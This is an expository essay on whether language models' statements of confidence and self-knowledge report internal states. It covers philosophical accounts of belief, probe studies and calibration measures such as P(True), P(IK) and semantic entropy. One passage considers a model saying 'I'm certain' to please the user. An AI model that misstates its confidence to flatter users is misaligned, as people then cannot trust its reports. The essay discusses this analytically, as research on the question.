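The stock denial is thousands of times more common in the small datasets that developers chose for post-training than in the pretraining text. The models became more likely to produce it at the same stage. After the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", OLMo 2's probability of continuing with "feelings" was 0.001 at the end of pretraining and 0.25 after training on the example dialogues.

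The *chat template*, the set of hidden markers that indicate whose turn it is to speak, also had a large effect. When Šekrst removed it from the finished model, the share of continuations that described the speaker as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%, and claims to have an inner life in answers to plain questions rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. Much of the trained self-description thus depends on the text being marked as the assistant's turn.

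This is good evidence about where such sentences come from, but its scope is limited. The models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is very small by current standards. Most of the items concerned consciousness and feelings. Only 12 of 1,250 continuations from the finished model counted as expressing uncertainty, and adding phrases such as "I don't know" to the search changed the classification of just one. Šekrst says that the causation condition has not been met, not that the study has refuted it. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, and their feelings still affect what they say.

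Šekrst points out that the people who rate a model's answers cannot see its internal states, so their ratings cannot correct a false denial of consciousness. Ratings can correct some false statements about knowledge, however, because raters can look up facts such as the date of a battle. If a model says "I don't know" about dates that it gets right when pressed, or "I'm certain" about dates that it gets wrong, a rater can detect the mismatch and training can reduce it. The model would still have learned these phrases from its training text, but its use of them would depend partly on whether its answers were right.

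A self-description can also be both trained and stable. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) gave 206 models a questionnaire about themselves and compared 67 of them before and after post-training. Post-training raised scores on a scale of warmth, absorption and sense of meaning in 62 of the 67 pairs. In an earlier round with 41 models, scores from three differently worded versions of the questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.84. Differences between models therefore persist when the questions are reworded, but a single model may still answer differently in different settings, which is compatible with Šekrst's results. The answers also may not describe anything inside the model, since training could have installed a consistent manner of speaking.

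### From "not a report" to "uninformative"

When a model writes "I don't know", the words could be evidence about whether its answer is right, even if the deflationists are correct on every point and the model means nothing, asserts nothing and describes no state of its own.

An old barometer has words like "Stormy" and "Fair" on its dial. It has no intentions, and no one can hold it to account. Suppose that in one year the needle pointed to "Stormy" on the mornings of 52 of the 65 stormy days and 30 of the 300 other days. The likelihood ratio is (52/65) / (30/300) = 8. The chance of a storm is 18% on an average day and 63% when the needle points to "Stormy" that morning. Leighton gives the similar example of a fuel gauge, which represents the fuel level by tracking it, even though no one is speaking.

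Tracing the origin of a phrase can explain why it is available, but not why it is used on a particular occasion. The barometer's dial has the word "Stormy" because an engraver learned it from other people and put it there, but the needle points to it today because of the air pressure. Šekrst's counts of training text similarly concern where a model's phrases came from. To find out why the model uses a particular phrase, we have to see what its statements vary with when the available phrases stay the same.

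Neither the barometer nor Šekrst's tape recorder asserts anything, yet only the barometer is a useful guide to today's weather, so the absence of assertion can't be what makes the tape uninformative. A model that said "I'm 90% sure" after every answer would be as uninformative as the tape, but if it said so more often when its answers were right, the statement would be evidence of accuracy, much as a barometer reading is evidence of the weather.

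When a colleague says "I know", you can rely on it partly because the colleague's reputation is at stake. You have no such assurance with a barometer, so you need evidence that it works, and that it works where you are, since air pressure falls with altitude. Likewise, if you know that Brandom's parrot is reliable, you can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, but you, not the parrot, make that inference and are responsible for it.

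The idea of moves in a practice gives a further reason to reject the conclusion. A hypothetical quiz uses the scoring that Ghosh and colleagues used: one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for "I don't know". It has three equally common types of question, which a player would get right 90%, 70% and 30% of the time. Answering earns an average of 0.7 points on the first type and 0.1 on the second, and loses 1.1 on the third. If many copies of the player follow different fixed rules about which types to answer, and we keep only the rule with the highest score, that rule will be to answer the first two types and say "I don't know" to the third.

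No copy needs any view about its own knowledge, yet "I don't know" now has a likelihood ratio of (0.3/1.9) / (0.7/1.1), or about 0.25. Hearing it divides the odds that the player would have been right by about four. The penalty has made the move informative by removing the rules that used it badly. Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer improves in much the same way. On their account it asserts nothing, because losing credibility isn't bad for it, but it still recalibrates in response to the complaints.

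The result depends on what the practice penalises. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the best rule would be to answer every question, because even a 30% chance of a point is better than none. The player would never say "I don't know", and giving an answer would no longer be evidence that the player knew it.

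## The realist reading: reports of something the model knows or believes

"I'm 90% sure" is a report only if the model has some state that the sentence is about. Realists hold that a model can have such a state, but they disagree about what a belief is, and so about what would show that a model has one. Much of the argument concerns *credences*, or degrees of belief. Someone who is 90% sure that it will rain has a credence of 0.9 in rain.

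### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

According to *interpretivism*, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, having a belief consists in behaving in certain ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a definition from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, since a man who takes an umbrella shows that he expects rain only if he also wants to stay dry.

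Whether this applies to chatbots depends on how much they can do. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that producing text gives a system plenty of scope for action, as it would for a person who lived entirely through text. They also point to coding agents, which plan and write software, run tests and change the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. But the user sets the agent's goal, a new session often starts with no memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of one set of desires.

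Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat may be instability, because a small change in a prompt can change what a model does. They sketch two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so the one playing chess today has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or the model may have a steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and say whatever serves it, so its shifting answers are evidence of lying. The second reply defends the idea that the model has beliefs, but it undermines the model's reports of them. If a model says "I'm certain" to please the user, it may well have a credence, but its words don't tell us what it is.

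In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a *quasi-belief* that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretivists think that this is all a belief is, but Chalmers leaves open whether real belief requires more. He accepts that even simple systems have quasi-beliefs, such as a robot vacuum cleaner whose map gives it quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

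Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the concept of quasi-belief is of limited use because a single prompt telling the model to play a villain can invert its quasi-beliefs. Chalmers can partly answer this, since he identifies the quasi-believer with the thread of one conversation, not with the model. A villain in a new conversation is therefore a different quasi-believer, but this answer doesn't help when the user introduces the villain halfway through an existing conversation.

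### States inside the model

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske take a belief to be an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and influences behaviour as a belief should. On their view, behaviour alone is not enough for belief. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) recommends that researchers who study the mechanisms of AI systems look for such attitudes, including subjective probabilities.

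Goldstein and Levinstein think the case that models have beliefs is easier to make on this view, because researchers can inspect every activation. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without being shown a board or told the rules. Using probes on its activations, researchers could tell whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. In another experiment, the researchers picked one of the four possible first moves and left every game that began with it out of training. The model did equally well on those games, which memorised lists of moves would not explain.

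Representing a board is not the same as believing something. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements that an internal state marking sentences as true or false must meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the state mostly matches the facts on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. A state that didn't match them could not help explain the model's success. But accuracy on a test set is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

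*Coherence* means that the state is logically consistent and stays the same when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a model that accepts a sentence should reject its negation. Many other properties also pass this test, such as being something that most Westerners believe.

*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark found that even among statements about cities, the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative statements.

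*Use* means that the model draws on the state to produce its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. A researcher could push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and see whether it now recommends a newspaper instead. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that nobody has a comprehensive test of use, because nobody knows the model's overall algorithm, and a model would use true beliefs quite differently to deceive than to inform.

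They don't claim that any model meets all four requirements. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* adds that tools for examining a model's internals cannot identify a state as a belief, rather than a desire or an intention, without evidence from behaviour. A statement of confidence also needs a state that comes in degrees, which the four requirements leave open.

### A pattern of dispositions

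Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that to believe something is just to be disposed to act, think and feel as a believer would. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Extraverts have brains that make them outgoing, but a creature with a very different brain and the same tendencies would be just as extraverted.

Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences such as surprise and doubt among the relevant tendencies, so he thinks that a system without consciousness could at best be a borderline believer. For such systems he coins the term *belief\**, which leaves consciousness out. Take the fact that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. A model has this belief* if it

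- consistently says so when asked,
- often says so when the fact bears on something else,
- rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- draws the obvious conclusions from it, and
- keeps doing all this until it meets evidence to the contrary.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which element is in that position. The model answered iron, listed the elements in order, and finally answered cobalt. Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of the time did not generally have beliefs*, although they came close enough for common knowledge such as the capital of France. Later models are more capable, but they still raise the practical problem he describes of finding where a model's beliefs* end and its wobbly answers begin.

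On this account, saying "I don't know" counts against having the belief*, so a model's statements about what it knows are part of what its belief* consists in. They can still be reports, which a speaker makes because of the state they describe. Schwitzgebel points out that dispositions can explain things, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile. In that sense, a model can say it is sure because it has the belief*.

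### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when scientists write that a model is 75% confident, they generally mean it literally. They reject the interpretation that the phrase is shorthand for token probabilities, because those concern which token comes next, while researchers ascribe to models confidence in claims about the world. They also reject the interpretation that it is shorthand for any useful number that one can extract from a model, whatever is going on inside. That would suit an engineer who only wants calibrated output, but many of these researchers say they want models to be honest about their internal states, and some warn that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if the model has its own confidence, which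 could differ from the number.

The realist reading is an account of what the researchers claim, and Keeling and Street treat whether the claim is true as a separate question. They find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of belief, but think the evidence is inconclusive. Probes show that a model's activations carry information about which sentences are true. But a desire could carry the same information if what the model wanted happened to correlate with what was true, and a state that marks sentences as true need not come in degrees.

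Keeling and Street are more sceptical about measurement. A model's stated confidence is randomly sampled, so another run might have produced a different number, and they conclude that a single statement cannot directly indicate a credence. That standard is too strict. A bathroom scale with a small random error still indicates weight, and they themselves suggest that people's reports of their confidence vary around their credences in a similar way. We can deal with random variation by asking many times. They also object that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the answers cluster around a credence, which is harder to answer. The answers might instead cluster around percentages that are common in human writing.

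### What "I'm sure" and "I know" add to a belief

On the realist reading, "I'm 95% sure it was 1571" is a claim about the speaker's credence, while "It was 1571" is about a battle. Philosophers call the first claim *second-order* because it is about a belief. It is false if the speaker's credence isn't 95%, even if the date is right. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of its answers to a set of questions, but only 60% of them are right. If it says "95%" each time, it reports its credence correctly but is badly overconfident. If its developers then train it to say "60%" on those questions without changing its credence, its statements become calibrated but are false as reports of that credence. This helps a user deciding how far to trust the answers, but it is a loss for someone who wants the model to be honest about its own state.

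In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people usually find out what they believe by thinking about the world rather than by looking inward. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things, such as armies and alliances, as you would if they asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because you look through the question about your belief to the question about the world. It works because the conclusion you reach is what you believe.

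If Evans is right about people, a model can report a belief without inspecting its own internal states. It could answer "Do you think it was 1571?" by going over what it has learned about the battle. People answer such questions the same way, so the answer can still report a belief even if the model "only thought about the question". But the speaker must also go on to use the conclusion. If a walker looks at a frozen pond and sincerely says the ice will hold, but won't step onto it, he hasn't clearly told us what he believes.

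Transparency also applies to only some statements about knowledge. A model can judge how likely a proposed date is to be correct by considering the evidence about the battle, and P(True) measures this kind of judgement. P(IK) is different because it concerns whether the model will be able to answer, which is not a fact about the battle. People often judge whether they can answer a question by trying to answer it, or by a feeling that the answer is on the tip of their tongue.

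Knowledge has further conditions. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five definitions from philosophy to language models. Under one, a model knows p if p is true and the model believes p and everything that follows from it. Another requires a justification, such as a rationale the model can give, and a third requires that the model came to believe p only because it was aiming at the truth. When they surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions.

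If knowing p requires that p be true, inspecting the model alone can't show whether its "I know" is correct. When a model says "I don't know" about a date, the statement can be correct because the model has no belief about the date, has a false one, or picked the right date by a lucky guess. So a right answer given under pressure doesn't prove that an earlier "I don't know" was false.

### Two objections to realism

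Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two common ways of arguing that language models have no minds. They call one the *robustness strategy*, and state it roughly as follows:

1. If a model has some ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. There is a task of that type on which the model fails.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the ability, because it is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

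A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorised the tutor's questions.

They reply that failures can have other causes. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", possibly because the software splits the word into tokens such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so that they never receive the separate letters. People also fail systematically. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. It is also hard to say which features of human belief a model would have to share. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but a system without that feeling might still have beliefs.

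These replies work well against arguments from a few odd mistakes, but less well when the dispute is about belief. A person can have an ability and fail to show it on some occasion. But on Schwitzgebel's view stability is part of what a belief* is, and interpretivists need stable behaviour to interpret. If a model gives a different date whenever the question is reworded, the realist can't just say that a hidden belief might lie behind the answers. The realist also needs an independent explanation of why the answers change, just as tokens explain the mistakes about "strawberry".

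Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models keep basic commitments of the kind that people rarely give up. They used branching conversations designed to talk models out of such commitments in science, history, geography, biology and mathematics. Across the models they tested, some conversations led a model to reverse or suspend a commitment. This is a difficulty for realists, but a limited one, because ordinary conversations may not follow these paths, and a model that gives way may be playing along with the user.

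Grzankowski and colleagues call the other argument the *etiological strategy*, because it appeals to the causes of a model's behaviour. In one version, mental states aren't needed to explain what a model says, because its training on human text already explains it. In the other, a model can't have mental states because it has the wrong kind of history. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, for example, argued that language models cannot have communicative intent, partly because their training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

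To show that mental states are superfluous, a critic needs an explanation that competes with the mental one and is better. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it only predicts the next token" usually meets neither condition. Explaining someone's trip to the kitchen by her nerve cells need not compete with explaining it by her wanting tea. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logic problem. And since "it predicts the next token" fits every possible output, we can't use it to work out what the model will do next. They answer objections based on a model's history by arguing that models may learn during training to represent people's states of mind, and that it is often an open question whether a given mental state requires a given history.

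The replies make a better case that a model has beliefs about the world than that its statements report those beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that when a model describes conscious experiences, its training on people's descriptions plausibly explains the words completely, and that this explanation does compete with one that appeals to mental states. Statements of confidence are an intermediate case. A model that reliably dates battles must carry information about their dates, but its "I'm 95% sure" might come from the way people write about famous battles. If so, the number will change with the topic and phrasing, but not when a researcher changes the model's internal state without changing the text.

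Grzankowski and colleagues themselves defend a *modest inflationism*. They argue that because people so readily ascribe mental states to models, we have some reason to accept those ascriptions, as long as the states are undemanding ones such as beliefs and nothing defeats the evidence. They urge much more caution about consciousness. Their example of an undemanding state is *F-belief*, named after Fodor, which requires only an internal representation that can be true or false and has the causal role of a belief. They say F-belief is a real mental kind even if human belief involves more.

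The definition is useful because it gives researchers something fairly precise to look for. Users' readiness to ascribe beliefs is weaker support, since people were also fooled by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. Even if a model had an F-belief about a battle, "I'm 95% sure" would report that belief only if the belief helped to produce the sentence.

### One statement and four measurements

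The realist accounts can disagree about what would make a statement of confidence true. In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model when the Battle of Lepanto took place, and it replies "1571. I'm 95% sure." Researchers then take four measurements.

- The token probability of "1571" is 0.62.
- When they ask the question 20 times, the model gives 1571 in 14 of its answers, or 70%.
- A probe that they trained to predict whether answers are right gives a reading of 0.55.
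- When they tell the model to answer only if it is at least 80% sure, it declines.

| What "95% sure" might be about | What it should match | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| The next token | Token probability | 0.62 |
| The model's tendency to give this answer | Agreement across samples | 0.70 |
| An internal representation of confidence (representationalism) | The probe, if what it reads meets the four criteria | 0.55 |
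| The credence that best explains what the model does (interpretivism, quasi-belief) | A value that fits its choices | Probably below 0.80 |
| A pattern of dispositions (Schwitzgebel) | The whole pattern | No single number |
| No state of the model (deflationary account) | Nothing | None |

Every account that gives a number puts it below 95%, but the accounts disagree about what the model should have said. If it had said "55%", a representationalist who trusted the probe would call the report accurate, someone who went by the samples would call it too low, and an interpretivist would find no reason in the refusal to object. Schwitzgebel's view suggests an in-between case, since the model talks as if it were nearly certain but doesn't act that way.

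The token probability and the sample agreement may not differ by more than chance. If the model answers with the single token "1571" and the researchers sample at temperature 1, the agreement will approach 0.62 as they take more samples. Getting 14 matching answers out of 20 is well within the range of chance for that rate. By contrast, a true rate of 95% would produce 14 or fewer matching answers only about once in 3,000 such experiments.

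Keeling and Street point out that temperature matters as well. Suppose the model's only other answer is 1572, with probability 0.38. At temperature 0.5, the probability of 1571 becomes 0.62² / (0.62² + 0.38²), or 0.73. At a temperature of about 0.17 it reaches 0.95, so the researchers could make the samples agree with the model's statement just by lowering the temperature. Keeling and Street think one could reasonably use the training temperature, typically 1, but they see the same problem in other sampling settings that users choose.

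The probe reading depends on the questions used to train the probe, and it may measure how obscure the battle is. The refusal sets only an upper limit on the model's credence, and only if the model is following the instruction. A model with a credence of 0.95 and a strong disposition to avoid mistakes might also decline. An interpretivist would want to see how the model behaved under many thresholds before settling on a credence.

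None of this decides whether the statement is informative, which depends on the model's record and not on what the statement is about.

### What would tell the readings apart

Deflationary and realist accounts predict different results when researchers vary the question, the model's internal state or the decision it has to make.

*Stability across framings* means that a model's stated confidence stays consistent when only the wording of the question changes. A model that says it is 95% sure the battle was in 1571 should also say it is about 5% sure that it was not, and should give a similar figure when a user asks casually or sounds doubtful. If the figure changes with the style of the conversation, it looks like a move in a practice. But a model that says "90%" after every answer would pass easily, so its confidence must also differ between questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability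 in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the probabilities that models assign. It distinguishes the strength of a belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs, so one high number doesn't show that a model's confidence is firm.

*Dependence on internal state* is the most direct test of whether a statement is a report. Researchers keep the text the same, change the activations that seem to carry the model's confidence, and check whether the stated number changes. If it doesn't, the statement probably doesn't report those activations. If it does, the intervention may still have only made the words "95%" more likely, without changing the model's confidence. A realist should therefore expect the same intervention to affect other behavior too, such as how readily the model gives up its answer when challenged.

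*Use in action* means that the model's decisions fit the confidence it states. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, if a model acts as if it has a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should be enough to reconstruct its answers to separate questions fairly well. A model that is 95% sure of a date should answer when told to do so only if it is at least 80% sure, accept a bet on it that risks four dollars to win one, and have little reason to look the date up. Real bets are difficult to arrange because a model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money, as Herrmann and Levinstein note. Researchers can instead use points or rules for when to answer, but training a model with these could teach it when to decline and what number to state as two separate habits. Kinds of decisions that the model never met in training are therefore better evidence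 that the same state guides both its decisions and its stated confidence.

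## The probability a model gives to its own answer being right

A model's statement that it is "95% sure" is informative only if something in the model varies with whether its answer is right. Researchers can look for this without relying on the model's stated confidence, and they mostly use five signals to do so.

| Signal | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | A question and one answer | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | The probability of that exact wording |
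| Sample agreement | The same question, run several times | Count how many runs give the most common answer | A share of the runs |
| Semantic entropy | The same runs | Group the answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups | Zero if all the answers mean the same, higher if they scatter |
| P(True) | A question and an answer the model proposed | Read off the probability of the reply "true" | A probability for that answer |
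| P(IK) | A question alone | Apply an extra output trained on the model's past successes and failures | A predicted chance of answering correctly |

### Wording, meaning and truth

Suppose a user asks who commanded the Christian fleet at Lepanto, and a model gives its possible answers these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Andrea Doria" | 0.40 |
| "John of Austria" | 0.25 |
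| "Don John of Austria" | 0.20 |
| "Don Juan de Austria" | 0.15 |

The last three answers all name the right man. The model would name him 60% of the time, but its single most probable answer is wrong, and no wording of the right answer has a probability above 0.25. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings of the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed total probability.

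*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows when competition between wordings can change the result of a multiple-choice test. If the only options are "John of Austria" and "Andrea Doria", the other wordings hold 0.35 of the probability, more than the 0.15 gap between the options. Competition could therefore explain the wrong choice, but not if the other wordings held less than 0.15.

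Length causes a similar distortion. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of only 0.35. Researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities to correct for this, although little theory justifies it.

Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings gives 0.60 for John of Austria, but that is only the probability that the model will name him. A model whose training text mostly credited Doria might name Doria 95% of the time and be wrong each time. We need an answer key to check calibration, which is whether the probability of giving an answer matches the probability that the answer is true.

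### The experiments of Kadavath and colleagues

Kadavath and colleagues did the founding study of these signals in 2022. They tested four models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All but one brief experiment used *base models*, which have only been pretrained.

When a multiple-choice prompt listed lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters were close to calibrated across BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. These probabilities were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

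A model can do well on multiple-choice questions just by comparing the listed options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and worked examples did not help. The model did better when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, and was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

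A model is worse at judging its own answers, as P(True) requires, than at judging options written by people, because its own mistakes tend to be ones it rates as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its discrimination.

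The researchers tested P(True) on trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, missing words in stories and short computer programs. When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was much more likely to be right than its answers in general. This difference grew with model size.

P(True) improved again when the model could see several of its own attempts. For the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", the prompt listed five sampled answers: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then had to judge whether "James Monroe" was right. The gain was significant on tasks with short answers and smaller on programs and worked maths solutions. The extra answers all came from the model itself, so the gain shows that a model leaves some of its own information unused when it judges a single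 answer in isolation.

In the brief experiment with post-training, the probabilities from an assistant trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. The training seems to have made the probabilities too extreme without removing the information in them.

### Predicting success before answering

To train P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training set, so the best prediction for that question was a two-thirds probability of "I know". They then added an output to the network and trained the whole network to predict the label from the question alone.

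The probability that a model's answer is right doesn't always measure what the model knows. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked a number in that range at random.

On new trivia questions P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The researchers then tested it on other kinds of question, and compared it with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python functions together. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

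| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Discrimination transferred very well to arithmetic but poorly to most other tasks. Calibration transferred worse than discrimination. On the missing-word questions, the version trained on trivia gave nearly every question a low P(IK), and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time. On school maths problems, the broader training changed P(IK) from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

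P(IK) responded sensibly to information in the prompt, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without added information. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Hints for maths problems also raised it, and hints that led to the right answer raised it more than faulty ones. If P(IK) reflected only which topics the model is good at, it would not change in this way, though it might still reflect how hard a question is for anyone.

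### Agreement and semantic entropy

Kadavath and colleagues also sampled 200 answers to each question and measured their entropy. They hypothesized that a model that doesn't know an answer will make up a different one each time. The measure had some success on trivia, but on programming it got worse as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with varied wording by grouping answers before computing the entropy. A second, smaller language model checks each pair of answers. If each answer implies the other in the context of the question, they go in the same group. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings, and the *semantic entropy* is

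SE = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of the three wordings is 0.94. The two answers that mean Paris form a group with probability 0.9, and the entropy of the meanings is only 0.33. (These figures use natural logarithms, so they are not in bits.)

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions, sampling ten answers to each question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings, and 0.687 for a simplified version of P(IK). A variant that counts the answers in each group, without using token probabilities, worked about as well, so the method can be used on closed models.

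The method, which groups a model's answers by meaning, is designed to catch errors that change from run to run. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might give KRAS G12C, which is right, in one run and KRAS G12D in the next. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the method can't catch a mistake that a model has learned from its training text and repeats every time. It can also group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful.

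### Why agreement can match accuracy

Nothing in pretraining mentions agreement between samples, so it is surprising that the share of samples giving an answer should match the chance that the answer is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. Pretraining penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. Leaving aside how the model divides the remaining probability, its average penalty is

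−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered the 70% to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They then assume that pretraining finds every such improvement that is easy for the network to learn. The assumption is plausible, but they can prove only weaker versions of it.

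The adjustment is easy only if the network can estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". To make "Paris" answers less likely by the right amount, it must start shifting probability at the first token. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training that rewards preferred answers, or when a model reasons step by step and can't predict its final answer at the start.

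In more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in single words or whole sentences. Size made no clear difference, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. This qualifies Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that calibration improves with size, although they measured the probabilities of letters and true-or-false replies. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family of models, training on example dialogues did little harm to calibration, but further training on pairs of better and worse answers damaged it badly.

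Base models that reasoned step by step through maths problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict a model's spread of answers from the question alone. The models whose spread was easiest to predict were also the best calibrated, as the theory implies.

### Agreement in newer models

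Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the full-size GPT-4.1's most common answer was right 48% of the time. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its samples agreed, but the answer they agreed on was right only 52% of the time. High agreement multiplied the odds of a right answer by only about 1.2. The same level of agreement multiplied the odds by about 1.6 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, which was slightly more accurate overall.

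Agreement was still positively correlated with accuracy in every comparison Ding made, on these questions and on competition maths, but some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. A smaller check on three Claude models found the same overconfidence in the strongest one. In two of the three size classes, GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, so a second model's agreement is not independent confirmation.

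Meyer and colleagues found repeated errors in newer models too. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions, then drew three more answers to each. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Agreement among the answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, but they are close to the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy in much weaker models.

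Many recent models are *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how training on answers that a program can check tends to lower a model's entropy and make its outputs less varied. If samples become more alike both when the model is right and when it is wrong, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

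*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* measured how well agreement between sampled answers predicted correctness in three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. With two samples, the average AUROC was 0.71 in mathematics, 0.67 in other sciences and 0.63 in the humanities. With eight, it rose to 0.79, 0.76 and 0.71. The paper also compared short and long reasoning in one of the models using equal compute, and agreement was a markedly weaker predictor with long reasoning. A likely reason is that a single long run already tries and discards several answers, so repeating it adds less.

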